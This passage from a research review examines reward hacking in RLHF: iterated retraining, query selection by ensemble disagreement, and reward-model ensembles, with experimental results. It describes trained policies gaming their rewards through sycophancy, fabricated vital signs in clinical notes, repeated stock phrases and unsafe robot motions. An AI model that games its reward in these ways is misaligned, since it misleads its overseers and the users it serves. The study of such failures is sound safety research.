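There is no theoretical guarantee that more rounds would have closed the gap. Wolf and colleagues relate their loop to performative prediction, the study of models whose use changes the data they must predict. A reward model is "performatively stable" if optimising a policy against it and then retraining on that policy's answers gives back the same reward model. Repeated retraining converges to a stable reward model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and a small change in the reward model changes the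 policy's answers only slightly. Reinforcement learning generally violates the last condition, because a slightly different reward can lead to a very different optimal policy.

### Policies that don't recover

The argument for continuing labels assumes that a policy can unlearn an exploit once it stops paying. Wolf and colleagues tested something close to this by comparing three ways to begin each round. The policy could restart from the original starting policy, continue from the end of the last round, or begin somewhere between the two:

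$$\pi_k^{\text{init}} = (1-\eta)\,\pi_{k-1}^{\text{init}} + \eta\,\pi_{k-1}.$$

Here the formula blends the parameters of the previous round's initial and final policies. With $\eta = 1$, training continues from the final policy, and smaller values undo part of what that policy learned during the round.

Restarting the policy was the most reliable method. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, and their average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. Restarted policies, with past comparisons sampled in the same way, improved every round. Blending led to steady improvement on average, and more so with the larger reward model, but it couldn't recover the seeds that had overoptimised badly.

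Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure of continued training to falling entropy, meaning that the policy's answers had become less varied. A toy case shows why this matters. Suppose a policy chooses between an exploit, with probability $p$, and a better answer whose reward is higher by $\Delta$. If a single parameter sets the log-odds between them, the basic policy gradient pushes that parameter towards the better answer with strength

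$$p\,(1-p)\,\Delta.$$

At $p = 0.5$ the push is $0.25\Delta$. At $p = 0.999$ it is about $0.001\Delta$, or 250 times weaker. It is this weak even if the reward model is now entirely right, because the policy hardly ever writes the answer that the correction favours.

Language models therefore may not unlearn an exploit. The Atari agents took a steady share of random actions, which helped them unlearn theirs. Restarting the policy each round, as Bai and colleagues did, avoids the problem by discarding the policy that learned the exploit, but it requires repeated training and limits how far optimisation can go. A restarted policy can also rediscover an old exploit, which is another reason to keep past comparisons.

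### Can retraining make the error worse?

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that ordinary iterated RLHF can reinforce the errors it is supposed to correct. The policy's answers determine what the reward model learns next, but standard training ignores this and maximises the current score. A policy that took future retraining into account would avoid overrated answers, because labels on them would soon lower its reward. In simplified form, the corrected objective for an answer $y$ is

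$$r(y) - \gamma\,\big(r(y)-U(y)\big)\,\lVert\nabla r(y)\rVert^2,$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $U$ is true utility and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. The squared gradient measures how easily a label on $y$ would change its score. With a score of 8, a true utility of 3, a squared gradient of 100 and $\gamma = 0.005$, the policy trains on 5.5 instead of 8. An answer with an accurate score keeps it.

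Gauthier and colleagues tested this on a known utility function with a single sharp peak in a ten-dimensional space. The reward model was a small neural network. In each iteration, it received five new samples scored with the exact utility and trained on the latest 50. Under standard iterated training, the policy first moved towards the peak and then drifted away, even though the reward model kept receiving correct labels. With the correction, the policy converged on the peak.

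This result measures gaming directly and counts against the view that accurate, continuing labels are sufficient. However, collapse was particularly likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true utility, and a larger one could substantially improve the standard method. The reward model also had only ten iterations' worth of data at any time. Fitting the newest samples may plausibly have distorted its scores elsewhere, creating a new error for the policy to exploit. The correction also had a considerable advantage because it used the true utility, which a reward model is supposed to estimate.

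The language-model version is less informative about gaming. A policy with 1 billion parameters wrote eight answers per prompt and trained on the highest-scoring one. Another language model supplied preferences in place of people, and these updated only the final layer of the reward model. After 500 iterations, a third model judged the results on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The corrected method beat standard iterated training by 440 to 256, with 121 ties, but it had used the preference model when choosing answers. A variant without that access, which estimated the error from recent changes in the reward model's own predictions, won by only 242 to 201, with 374 ties.

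These figures measure general answer quality, not whether the reward model's score rose while quality fell. The experiment also had no frozen reward model for comparison, so it can't show whether retraining did harm or only helped less than it could have.

Some methods retrain the reward model without new human labels in every round. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes one called APO, which trains the reward model and the policy against each other in alternating steps. The survey warns that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other and settle on a form of gaming that is harder to detect. That risk seems greatest when the two receive little new information from outside.

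### Penalties written during training

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, mentioned earlier for its failed attempt at retraining, leaves the reward model alone and updates a written list of faults. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores and proposes at most one new penalty. A smaller model then checks every answer against the list, and the policy trains on

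$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda \sum_{j\in B_t} h_j(x,y).$$

$B_t$ is the current list, $h_j$ is 1 if the answer to prompt $x$ shows fault $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. A penalty leaves the list when no sampled answer triggers it.

The study measured gaming by checking whether scores on outside benchmarks fell as the reward-model score rose. Some of the study's researchers had also built MindEval, the counselling benchmark. The policy was a 35-billion-parameter model that uses about 3 billion of them at a time, and each run lasted 200 steps.

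| Task and method | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Creative writing, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic". A single reply that begins with "Okay" is harmless, so a labeller comparing one pair has little reason to object to it, but someone reading 32 answers can notice the repetition. Collecting more pairwise comparisons may therefore be the wrong way to fix this kind of exploit.

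The habit also grew while penalties were in use, until one of them explicitly covered it. Each sample contains 32 answers, two for each of 16 prompts, and a penalty needs evidence from at least two prompts. If a fault occurs independently in 1% of answers, a sample has only a 4% chance of containing that evidence, compared with 84% if the fault occurs in 10% of answers. The language model must also recognise the fault.

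The failed retraining is weaker evidence against iterated RLHF than it first appears, because the researchers used a rule to label the roughly 15,000 pairs they added to the original 30,000. The preferred answer had to trigger no known penalty and score in the top quarter by the original reward model, while the rejected answer had to trigger at least one penalty. The new pairs could therefore correct the reward model on faults that already had a penalty, but not on other faults that the original model rewarded. The policy then found mostly new exploits. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the gold model compared the new answers on overall quality, so its labels could also correct faults that nobody had identified.

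### Labels before and after optimisation

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, call iterated RLHF the usual defence against reward hacking but object that each round needs more labels and another training run. They instead use one batch of expert labels to correct a language-model judge before the final optimisation, and ask which answers the experts should label.

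Their theory helps explain why labels on an optimised policy are so useful. In a stylised case, a base model gives bad answers with a total probability of 0.001, spread evenly over 100 kinds, and the judge overrates all of them. Even after 71,000 labels on the base model's answers, there is at least a 95% chance that bad answers will make up more than a tenth of the trained model's output, if optimisation is strong enough for the theorem to apply. About 1,500 labels are enough to prevent this, with the same confidence, when they come from what the researchers call the envelope. They build this by optimising a model against the uncorrected judge, then giving extra weight to that model's less likely answers.

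The contrast is so large partly because each label in this case corrects only the exact answer it was given for. A reward model that generalised from one bad answer to similar ones would need fewer labels under either scheme. Dandapanthula and colleagues also tested the method on clinical notes and a controlled sycophancy task. Reward hacking persisted when they corrected the judge with labels on the base model's answers, but decreased when they used labels from the envelope. The judge doesn't change during the final optimisation, so these experiments test where to collect labels, not whether to keep collecting them.

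### The size of the models

The experiments that simulated iterated RLHF used language models that are very small by current standards. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, about 430 times as many as the policy in Wolf and colleagues' study. Wolf and colleagues chose a small policy partly because of its cost and partly because Gao and colleagues had found that policy size didn't change the shape of the overoptimisation curve.

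That finding concerns average scores, and it may not extend to the kinds of exploit a policy can discover. A 410-million-parameter model that writes at most 256 tokens, or a couple of hundred words, has little chance of misleading a careful reader with a long and subtly wrong argument. Larger reward models, however, made several of the iterated methods work better. Developers have run the loop on much larger policies, with up to 52 billion parameters in Bai and colleagues' work and 70 billion in Llama 2, but their reports lack the controls to isolate the effect of fresh labels on gaming. *Evolving Penalties* did measure gaming while a 35-billion-parameter counselling model trained against a retrained reward model, but that test retrained the reward model only once and used no new human labels.

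## Uncertain queries compared with random queries

Choosing queries by disagreement has sometimes beaten random choice and sometimes done worse. The mixed record starts with the 2017 experiments.

### Games and simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues tested their selection rule against a variant of the algorithm in which the synthetic oracle compared randomly chosen pairs and three predictors still supplied the reward. A second variant had only one predictor and also used random pairs, because the selection rule relies on disagreement between predictors. The difference between the full algorithm and the first variant measures the effect of selection, and the difference between the two variants measures the effect of averaging three predictors.

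The tests covered eight robot tasks and seven Atari games, and the results are again learning curves without final scores. Christiano and colleagues' only comment on uncertainty-based selection is that it "actually impairs performance" in some tasks, which they don't name. With only three to five runs per task, a small effect in either direction would be hard to distinguish from chance.

They don't explain the harm either, but an obvious weakness of the rule is that it scores each pair separately. If one odd situation produces twenty high-variance pairs, the oracle may have to label all twenty, even though the predictors would have learned most of what they needed from the first few, and this leaves fewer labels for ordinary play.

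Ibarz and colleagues went back to querying random clips in 2018. They report that selecting clips by the ensemble's uncertainty estimates did not improve on random choice and slowed the reward model's updates. Slow updates weaken a defence against gaming because the policy keeps earning reward for an exploit until the reward model is updated. The best Atari evidence for online reward-model training is that gaming did not persist while labelling continued. That result came from random queries, so selection by disagreement does not explain it.

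Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, compared selection rules more systematically, using six simulated teachers. One teacher always prefers the clip with the higher true reward. Each of the others departs from this in one way:

- choosing with probabilities from the Bradley–Terry formula
- reversing 10% of its answers
- skipping pairs in which neither clip earns much
- calling close pairs equal
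- giving more weight to the end of a clip, so that a reward ten steps earlier counts about a third as much

Lee and colleagues tested the rules on Quadruped, a simulated four-legged walker, with ten runs per setting. Ensemble disagreement and the entropy of a single predictor both led to higher true returns than random choice. A rule that spread queries over as many different clips as possible did no better than random choice and took longer to compute. With the teacher that calls close pairs equal, the uncertainty rules produced more ties than the other rules but still led to better walkers. The researchers expect this is because uncertain queries give the reward model a lot of information. A tie can also be informative, because it can show that two clips with different predicted scores are worth the same.

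This is the best result for disagreement among the game and robot experiments, but part of it may come from the set-up. Candidate pairs came from all the agent's past behaviour, whereas the 2017 algorithm drew them only from the current policy's behaviour. If the store holds 50 equal batches of experience, a random clip comes from the newest batch only 2% of the time. Random choice is then a weak baseline, because it uses most labels on behaviour the policy no longer shows. Lee and colleagues conclude that the effects of such design choices vary with the task.

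### One pair from sixteen answers

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report a much larger benefit for language models. Their policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had undergone supervised fine-tuning but no RLHF. They simulated the labeller with a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The simulated labeller scored both answers, converted the scores to choice probabilities with the Bradley–Terry formula, and sampled its choice from those probabilities.

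The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, compared four algorithms:

| Algorithm | Answers that receive labels | Updates | Pair sent to the labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting policy's | Reward model first, then policy, after all labels are in | Random |
| Periodic | Latest round's policy | Both retrained from their starting points every 25,600 labels | Random |
| Online | Current policy's | Both adjusted after every 64 labels | Random two of sixteen answers |
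| Information-directed | Current policy's | Both adjusted after every 64 labels | Highest-variance pair among sixteen answers |

Sixteen answers make 120 possible pairs. For each pair, an ensemble of 100 members predicts the labeller's choice, and the algorithm sends the labeller the pair with the highest variance in those predictions, the same criterion as in 2017. The members are small networks on top of one shared language model, so they add less than 5% to the number of parameters and avoid most of the computation needed to train several complete reward models. Each member combines a network that learns with a fixed random one. The random networks make the members disagree at first, and training brings their predictions together where there are labels. A separate output, trained alongside the ensemble, gives the single reward estimate used to train the policy.

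The information-directed algorithm used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that the offline algorithm reached with 200,000. The win rate is the probability that the simulated labeller prefers the trained policy's answer to the starting policy's, averaged over 1,000 prompts not used in training.

That tenfold saving can't all be credited to selection, because the information-directed algorithm also learns online. The relevant control is the online algorithm that chooses pairs at random. Asghari and colleagues conclude that online learning and uncertainty-guided selection each bring enormous gains, but they plot the two algorithms' win rates without stating how many labels selection saves on its own. The comparison is otherwise fairly clean. The reward models differ slightly, with a linear output layer in one and a small neural network in the other, but the researchers found that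 the network did not help the other algorithms.

The periodic algorithm represents iterated RLHF poorly at this scale. Its first round ends at 25,600 labels, so at 20,000 it has learned only from the starting policy's answers. A loop with shorter rounds might have narrowed the gap.

An example from the paper shows how selection saves labels. The prompt asked whether a comment about water-rich vegetables was positive or negative. The pair of answers with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." If fourteen of the sixteen answers meant "positive" and two meant "neutral", only 28 of the 120 possible pairs would contain a real difference, so about three in four random queries would compare equivalent answers. Avoiding those queries is useful, but it has little to do with finding exploits.

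### A collapse under fresh labels

Earlier online algorithms had a problem that Asghari and colleagues call tanking: after some number of batches, the win rate collapsed even though new labels kept arriving. Going back to an earlier version of the policy or lowering the learning rate helped, but both cost performance. Their own fix changes how strongly the policy learns from each answer. If $p$ is the predicted probability that an answer beats its rival, the learning signal for that answer becomes

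$$p - \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number that they call an affirmative nudge.

If one answer in a pair has a 70% chance of winning, the signals without the nudge are +0.2 for the better answer and −0.2 for the worse. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.05, an invented value, they become +0.25 and −0.15. The original signals sum to zero, so the policy gets no overall push towards the answers it has just written, and lowering the probability of a bad answer can raise the probability of unsampled ones. The nudge plausibly works by counteracting this drift, though the researchers show only that it works.

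The collapse could have been reward gaming, but unstable training is the more likely explanation because a small change to the policy update fixed it. This doesn't rule out gaming, since a gentler update can also keep a policy away from exploits. The simulated labeller serves as the gold reward model here, and it judged the policy's answers to be worse during the collapse, as it would under gaming. But gaming also requires a high learned reward, which Asghari and colleagues don't report for the collapse. If the learned reward fell too, the training had merely become unstable. In either case, labels on the current policy's answers were not enough to prevent the collapse.

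The paper's most striking number, a 1,000-fold gain in label efficiency, is an extrapolation. The researchers fitted the win rate $w$ after $n$ labels with

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b},$$

using separate values of $a$ and $b$ for the offline and information-directed algorithms. They then projected that a million labels with information-directed selection would match a billion collected offline. The experiments had 200,000 training prompts with one label each, so the projection extends one curve fivefold and the other 5,000-fold.

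Small errors in the fit have a large effect when the curves are extrapolated that far. To match the information-directed algorithm at $n$ labels, the offline algorithm needs a number of labels that grows as $n^{b_1/b_2}$, where $b_1$ comes from the information-directed algorithm's curve and $b_2$ from the offline algorithm's. A tenfold gain at 20,000 labels and a 1,000-fold gain at a million imply a ratio $b_1/b_2$ of about 2.2. If the true ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million labels would be about 230-fold.

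### Informative queries and good training pairs

Melikidze and colleagues found that the most uncertain pairs were worse than random ones for fine-tuning a policy. They collected datasets with different selection rules, using the same prompts and an AI judge as the labeller. On each dataset they trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model and, separately, fine-tuned a policy of the same size directly on the labelled pairs. The table gives the gains over the untrained starting model, on scales from 0 to 1:

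| Pair chosen | Policy: average of four benchmarks | Reward model: RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two answers that each look best (Thompson sampling) | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| One that looks best, one that looks worst (DRTS) | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest plausible difference (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 |

The researchers treat differences below 0.008 for policies and 0.02 for reward models as noise. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain pair clearly harmed the policy, and its 0.019 advantage for the reward model falls just within the noise range.

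This can be reconciled with the DeepMind result because the two studies used their labels differently. Melikidze and colleagues trained their policy directly on the selected pairs, and a policy learns little from a pair of similarly good answers. In Asghari and colleagues' online algorithms, the labels train a reward model, and the policy learns mostly from other pairs, such as the highest- and lowest-scoring of its sixteen answers. A query can therefore be informative for a reward model and still be a poor example for a policy. The defence proposed in 2017 uses labels to correct a reward model, so the reward-model column is more relevant, and in that column, selecting uncertain queries barely helped.

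Melikidze and colleagues' main claim, that their pipeline can match other methods with a sixth of the labels, is also about the policy. Policies fine-tuned on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB beat those trained on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models, however, needed about 40,000 selected pairs to equal one trained on the complete dataset without active selection. Even the policy result depended on the training method, since random pairs did remarkably well with two alternatives to the main fine-tuning algorithm once the dataset was large.

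Cercola and colleagues found a clearer gain for the reward model in a much smaller experiment. They built the policy and reward model from Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter language model, and used another reward model in place of human annotators. After 1,400 labels, the reward model trained on random queries averaged 56.1% accuracy on held-out comparisons over three runs. Accuracy was 59.6% when rivals were chosen purely by variance, and 59.7% with an even mixture of variance and predicted strength.

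A single longer run used 3,500 labels. Random queries reached 54.9% accuracy, choosing purely by variance reached 58.7%, and choosing rivals purely for their predicted strength reached 63.5%. All five mixtures beat random queries in both tests, which suggests a real advantage. But guessing would score 50%, and random queries did no better with more labels, so these reward models were weak throughout. Cercola and colleagues evaluated only the reward models' accuracy and left the trained policy's behaviour to future work.

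### Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

Uncertainty estimates can also be used to choose which evaluator makes a comparison. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) use a fast reward model during policy training for comparisons where its uncertainty is low, and send the rest to a slower language-model judge that reasons before answering. Such a judge can be much more accurate. On the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether an evaluator can disregard an answer's style, a leading reward model was right 46.6% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, while DeepSeek-R1, used as a judge, scored 78.9%.

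Their reward model compares two answers directly and outputs

$$\frac{g}{u}, \qquad u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda v},$$

where $g$ is the raw difference in reward, $v$ grows as the pair becomes less like the training data, and $\lambda$ sets how much this matters. A raw difference of 2 means an 88% chance of winning when $u$ is 1, but only 73% when $u$ is 2. Comparisons with $u$ above a threshold go to the judge. A toss-up between two familiar answers has a small $g$ but also a small $u$, so it stays with the reward model.

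Sending the judge the comparisons where the reward model was uncertain gave more accurate preferences and better results from the trained policy than sending the same number of randomly chosen comparisons. This is encouraging for the general idea of reserving expensive judgements for cases where a reward model is uncertain.

Routing can correct a gamed reward sooner than collecting labels for later retraining, because the judge's verdict replaces the reward model's in the same policy update. The correction also doesn't depend on how the reward model generalises. But routing leaves the reward model unchanged, so if the model's uncertainty about a similar exploit later falls below the threshold, the policy will be rewarded for that exploit.

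### From fewer labels to less gaming

A selection method that saves labels plausibly also reduces gaming. Much gaming comes from missing data, and Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on more comparisons held up better under optimisation. If selection makes 20,000 labels as useful as 200,000, the reward model should have fewer errors for the policy to exploit.

But the benefit may be modest. Under Aouad and colleagues' $\sqrt{\log M}$ law, going from 20,000 to 200,000 comparisons would raise the best attainable gold score by only about 11%, although that law is at best a rough guide to adaptive labelling.

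A more serious objection is that label efficiency is usually averaged over ordinary answers, while gaming depends on the few answers that training will push the policy towards. A selection rule could improve the overall accuracy of Robometer, the frozen robot reward model, without fixing the wrong-drawer problem. For this reason, Cercola and colleagues' accuracy figures and Melikidze and colleagues' RewardBench 2 results are weak evidence about gaming.

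None of the studies so far in this section reports how query selection changed the gap between learned and true reward during policy training. Christiano and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, and Asghari and colleagues did measure performance by the true or simulated standard, so severe gaming would have lowered their scores. But a lower score could also mean that the agent learned slowly, and an agent making real progress could score higher while still exploiting the learned reward. Melikidze and colleagues did not train a policy against their reward model, though they mention that stronger reward models might increase the risk of reward hacking.

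Dandapanthula and colleagues come closest to the missing test, because they changed which answers received labels and then measured the gaming. In their clinical experiment, a model wrote notes from transcripts of doctor-patient conversations, and a language-model judge scored the notes for completeness. The judge overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure nobody had mentioned. A more capable model, standing in for physicians, labelled eight notes, and the researchers used these labelled notes to revise the judge's scoring instructions before training the policy.

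The share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% during training when the eight notes came from the starting model. It fell to 1.0% when they came from the envelope, the sampling method based on a model already optimised against the judge. The original judge's completeness score rose in both cases, so it didn't reveal the increase in invented vital signs.

In the sycophancy task, a model answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong belief, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. Optimising against that judge raised the error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. With 256 labels on the starting model's answers, the error rate stayed above 33%, but the same number of labels on answers from the envelope reduced it to 2.1%. The choice of queries can therefore greatly affect gaming. However, the envelope favours answers that a policy would produce under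 optimisation, whether or not an ensemble's members disagree about them, so this improvement can't be credited to uncertainty.

An experiment on uncertainty itself could use that design with a reward model that keeps learning. Three policies would train against ensembles with the same structure, each given the same number of labels at the same times. One ensemble would learn from random pairs, another from the pairs with the highest variance, and the third from a mixture. A run with a frozen reward model would confirm that the exploits persist without correction. A gold reward model would supply the labels, and the experimenters would track its scores and the learned scores at equal KL divergence, so that a policy could not look safer merely because it had changed less.

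Researchers should also plant exploits whose causes they know. One could be the length bias described earlier, which all the predictors may share. Another could involve a subject missing from the early comparisons, where the predictors are more likely to disagree. For each exploit, the experiment would record how often the policy uses it, when a labeller first sees it, and how many labels it takes to eliminate it. Selecting queries by disagreement might work well on the unfamiliar subject but fail on length, and an overall win rate would obscure that difference.

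Such a test would need many more runs than the 2017 ablations had. If gaming occurs in one run out of five, there is about a 50% chance that none of three runs will show it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in gaming from 20% of runs to 5%, the experimenters would need about 75 runs with each selection rule.

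## Whether ensembles disagree where the reward is being exploited

Selecting queries by variance can expose an exploit only if the reward models disagree about it. In the earlier example of three pairs, every predictor scored the exploit highly, so the rule ranked it last. Most experiments relevant to how often this happens used disagreement to penalise answers, not to choose queries, but they still give evidence about whether the models disagree.

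### Disagreement as a penalty

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated Gao and colleagues' design with ensembles of five reward models. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 1.4 billion, and each proxy in the main tests had 44 million. All five proxies started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same comparisons, which covered 46,000 prompts. They differed only in the random starting values of their output layer and the order of the data. In some runs the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate the rate at which human labellers disagree.

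The ensembles combined the five scores into a reward in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. Under best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, using the lowest score or the variance penalty produced no overoptimisation, but plain averaging did overoptimise when the labels were noisy. The ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average for single reward models, and up to about 75% higher with noisy labels.

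Under reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it until the researchers added a small KL penalty of 0.01, which did not notably reduce performance. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as strong, and performance suffered.

Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance among the five reward models during reinforcement learning. When the policy trained on the average score, as the 2017 agent did, the variance almost tripled with clean labels and grew about 2.5-fold with noisy ones. This is good evidence that optimisation leads a policy towards answers on which an ensemble disagrees. With the variance penalty and noisy labels, the variance rose by only about 20%, so there is much less disagreement for a selection rule to use when the policy is penalised.

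A query rule can miss exploits even when average variance rises. The 2017 rule ranks pairs from the current policy against each other, so a rise that affects all of the policy's answers equally leaves the ranking unchanged. The rule also measures disagreement differently from the penalty. Suppose three reward models score an exploit above an ordinary answer by 9, 6 and 4 points. The variance of these leads is 4.2, which is large enough for a penalty to matter. But the 2017 rule uses the predicted probabilities that a person will prefer the exploit. These are 0.9999, 0.998 and 0.982, and their variance is only 0.00006. Because the models agree that the exploit is better and differ only on how much, a penalty could discourage an answer that the query rule would never select.

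Small ensembles add a further problem, because a few models give only a rough estimate of the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, calculate that for normally distributed scores the relative error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{K-1}},$$

where $K$ is the number of reward models. That is 71% for five models and 100% for the three in the 2017 algorithm. If one candidate's true variance is twice another's, three models will rank the two in the wrong order a third of the time.

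Their paper is theoretical and has no experiments. It derives Coste and colleagues' three rules from a single formula for a cautious reward,

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-r_k/\beta}\Big),$$

which approaches the average score when $\beta$ is large and the lowest score when $\beta$ is small. The variance penalty is a version for normally distributed scores. With $\beta = 1$, an exploit that three models score at 10, 1 and 1 earns about 1.4 instead of its average of 4. An exploit with scores of 7, 7 and 7 still earns 7, whatever the value of $\beta$.

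### Exploits that every member rewarded

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much the members of an ensemble have in common. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed, which also determined the sample of pretraining text. For each of three tasks, they then fine-tuned each model five times as a reward model, giving 25 reward models per size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that stick to the facts of the source.

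The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. On the Reddit task, the largest ones averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when picking the best of 16 answers, two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time on both the Reddit and assistant tasks. Models that shared pretraining with the one that picked the answer scored it much higher than models with different pretraining did, and this gap remained in larger models.

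Training a policy also made the reward models' rankings of its answers less similar, most of all when the KL penalty was weak and between models with different pretraining. This is consistent with the variance that Coste and colleagues measured. In this study, the reward models for the Reddit and assistant tasks were trained on human comparisons.

Ensembles with different pretraining were also better as rewards. When the largest reward models chose the best of 64 Reddit summaries, their choice beat the starting policy's summary by the following margins, according to a larger reward model:

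| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five models that differ only in fine-tuning | 87.3% |
| Five models that differ in pretraining | 90% |

During reinforcement learning, the larger reward model's scores sometimes fell while the reward the policy was trained on rose. This happened most with single reward models and often with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. When the members also differed in pretraining, it happened only with the smallest reward models. Scores from a separate language-model judge, not trained on the same preference data, showed more gaming than the larger reward model's scores did.

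Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for habits that the trained policies had and the preference data did not. They trained policies on an ensemble with different pretraining and on each of its members separately:

- On the assistant task, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the data contained lists. After training, lists appeared in roughly half the answers of the ensemble's policy and of three members' policies.
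- Reddit summaries doubled in length under the ensemble, and the longest sequence they shared with the original post also doubled.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and dropped numbers, which leaves fewer facts to get wrong.

The researchers conclude that the ensemble failed to prevent these exploits because its members all scored them as improvements. The evidence is indirect, since they compared the policies' behaviour and did not report how much the members' scores varied on the exploits. The policies trained on only three of the five members came to use lists in about half of their answers, so the members' scores for lists may have differed somewhat. For length and missing numbers, the members' policies all drifted the same way.

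Their explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary, where two answers are about equally good, and underestimate it far from the training data. A policy can move its answers to a region where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

The growing variance and the shared exploits are compatible. Suppose each model's error on an answer is a shared part with variance $S$ plus an individual part with variance $I$, both normally distributed. Disagreement reveals only the individual part. The average of $K$ models has an error with variance $S + I/K$, and the shared part accounts for

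$$\frac{S}{S+I/K}$$

of it. If $S$ and $I$ are equal, this is 75% with three models, 83% with five and 99% with a hundred. A larger ensemble therefore measures disagreement better, but more of the error that remains is of the kind that disagreement can't reveal.

If the error variances were the same for every answer, optimising the average would not increase disagreement, because the average and the spread of normal variables are independent. The increase in both studies therefore suggests that optimisation moves policies towards answers on which the ensemble members make larger errors. An ensemble can detect this movement but still miss a particular exploit.

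### A misleading feature in the data

Reward models can share errors even without shared pretraining. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained small reward networks from scratch for three simulated robot-arm tasks: reaching a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. A synthetic oracle supplied 52,326 comparisons for each task. The researchers then trained policies on the frozen rewards.

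| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In each task, the learned reward also scored the bad policy above the policy trained on the true reward, so weak optimisation can't explain the failures.

In the feeding task, for example, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly all the training data. The reward model learned to favour a low signed difference between the spoon's position and the mouth's, instead of a short distance between them. In front of the face, the two measures rank positions identically. But the signed difference might be +10 cm in front of the mouth, 0 at the mouth and −10 cm behind the head, so the robot received more reward for moving the spoon past the patient's face than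 for feeding the patient. In the reaching task, fast movement happened to go with slightly higher reward in that task's data, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin.

Tien and colleagues used single reward models, so they did not test whether an ensemble would have agreed. It plausibly would have, because every resampled training set would contain the same misleading pattern, as in the earlier example of answer length. However, the data don't determine what happens behind the head, so some networks might learn the real distance and others the signed difference. The ensemble would then disagree about positions behind the head, which is where disagreement would be useful. Whether this happens depends on whether the networks all tend to learn the simpler rule, which these experiments don't measure.

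Eisenstein and colleagues recommend that future work instead measure how far behaviour has moved from the training data. Tien and colleagues tried penalising the policy for this distance, which they estimated with a learned classifier. Performance got even worse because the policy could exploit the classifier too.

Some exploits may also resemble the training data. The assistant reward models in *Helping or Herding?* were trained on about 22,000 comparisons. If 8% of the answers on each side contained a list, independently of the other side, then about 3,200 comparisons had a list in only one answer. A single answer with a list was therefore ordinary, but the policy wrote an abnormal number of them.

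### How well disagreement tracks error

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) most directly tests whether ensemble disagreement can guide the choice of which comparisons to label. Gleave and Irving used human comparisons of summaries, and reward models with 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They trained one model on all the comparisons and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on a subset of the comparisons, with labels drawn from those probabilities, and measured whether the ensembles made larger errors on pairs where their members disagreed more.

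The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three ensemble members and reached at most 0.36, with 42 members. Suppose a rule selects the tenth of pairs with the most disagreement. If disagreement and error follow a bivariate normal distribution, the selection would include about 20% of the worst tenth of errors at a correlation of 0.25 and about 25% at 0.36. Random selection would include 10%, so disagreement is better than chance but misses most of the worst errors.

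Gleave and Irving trained a 417-million-parameter model on 4,096 labels, selecting each comparison to label from 16 random candidates. Over five runs, selecting the comparisons with the highest variance across the ensemble did not produce a significantly more accurate reward model than selecting at random. Neither did selecting the comparisons on which a single reward model was least certain.

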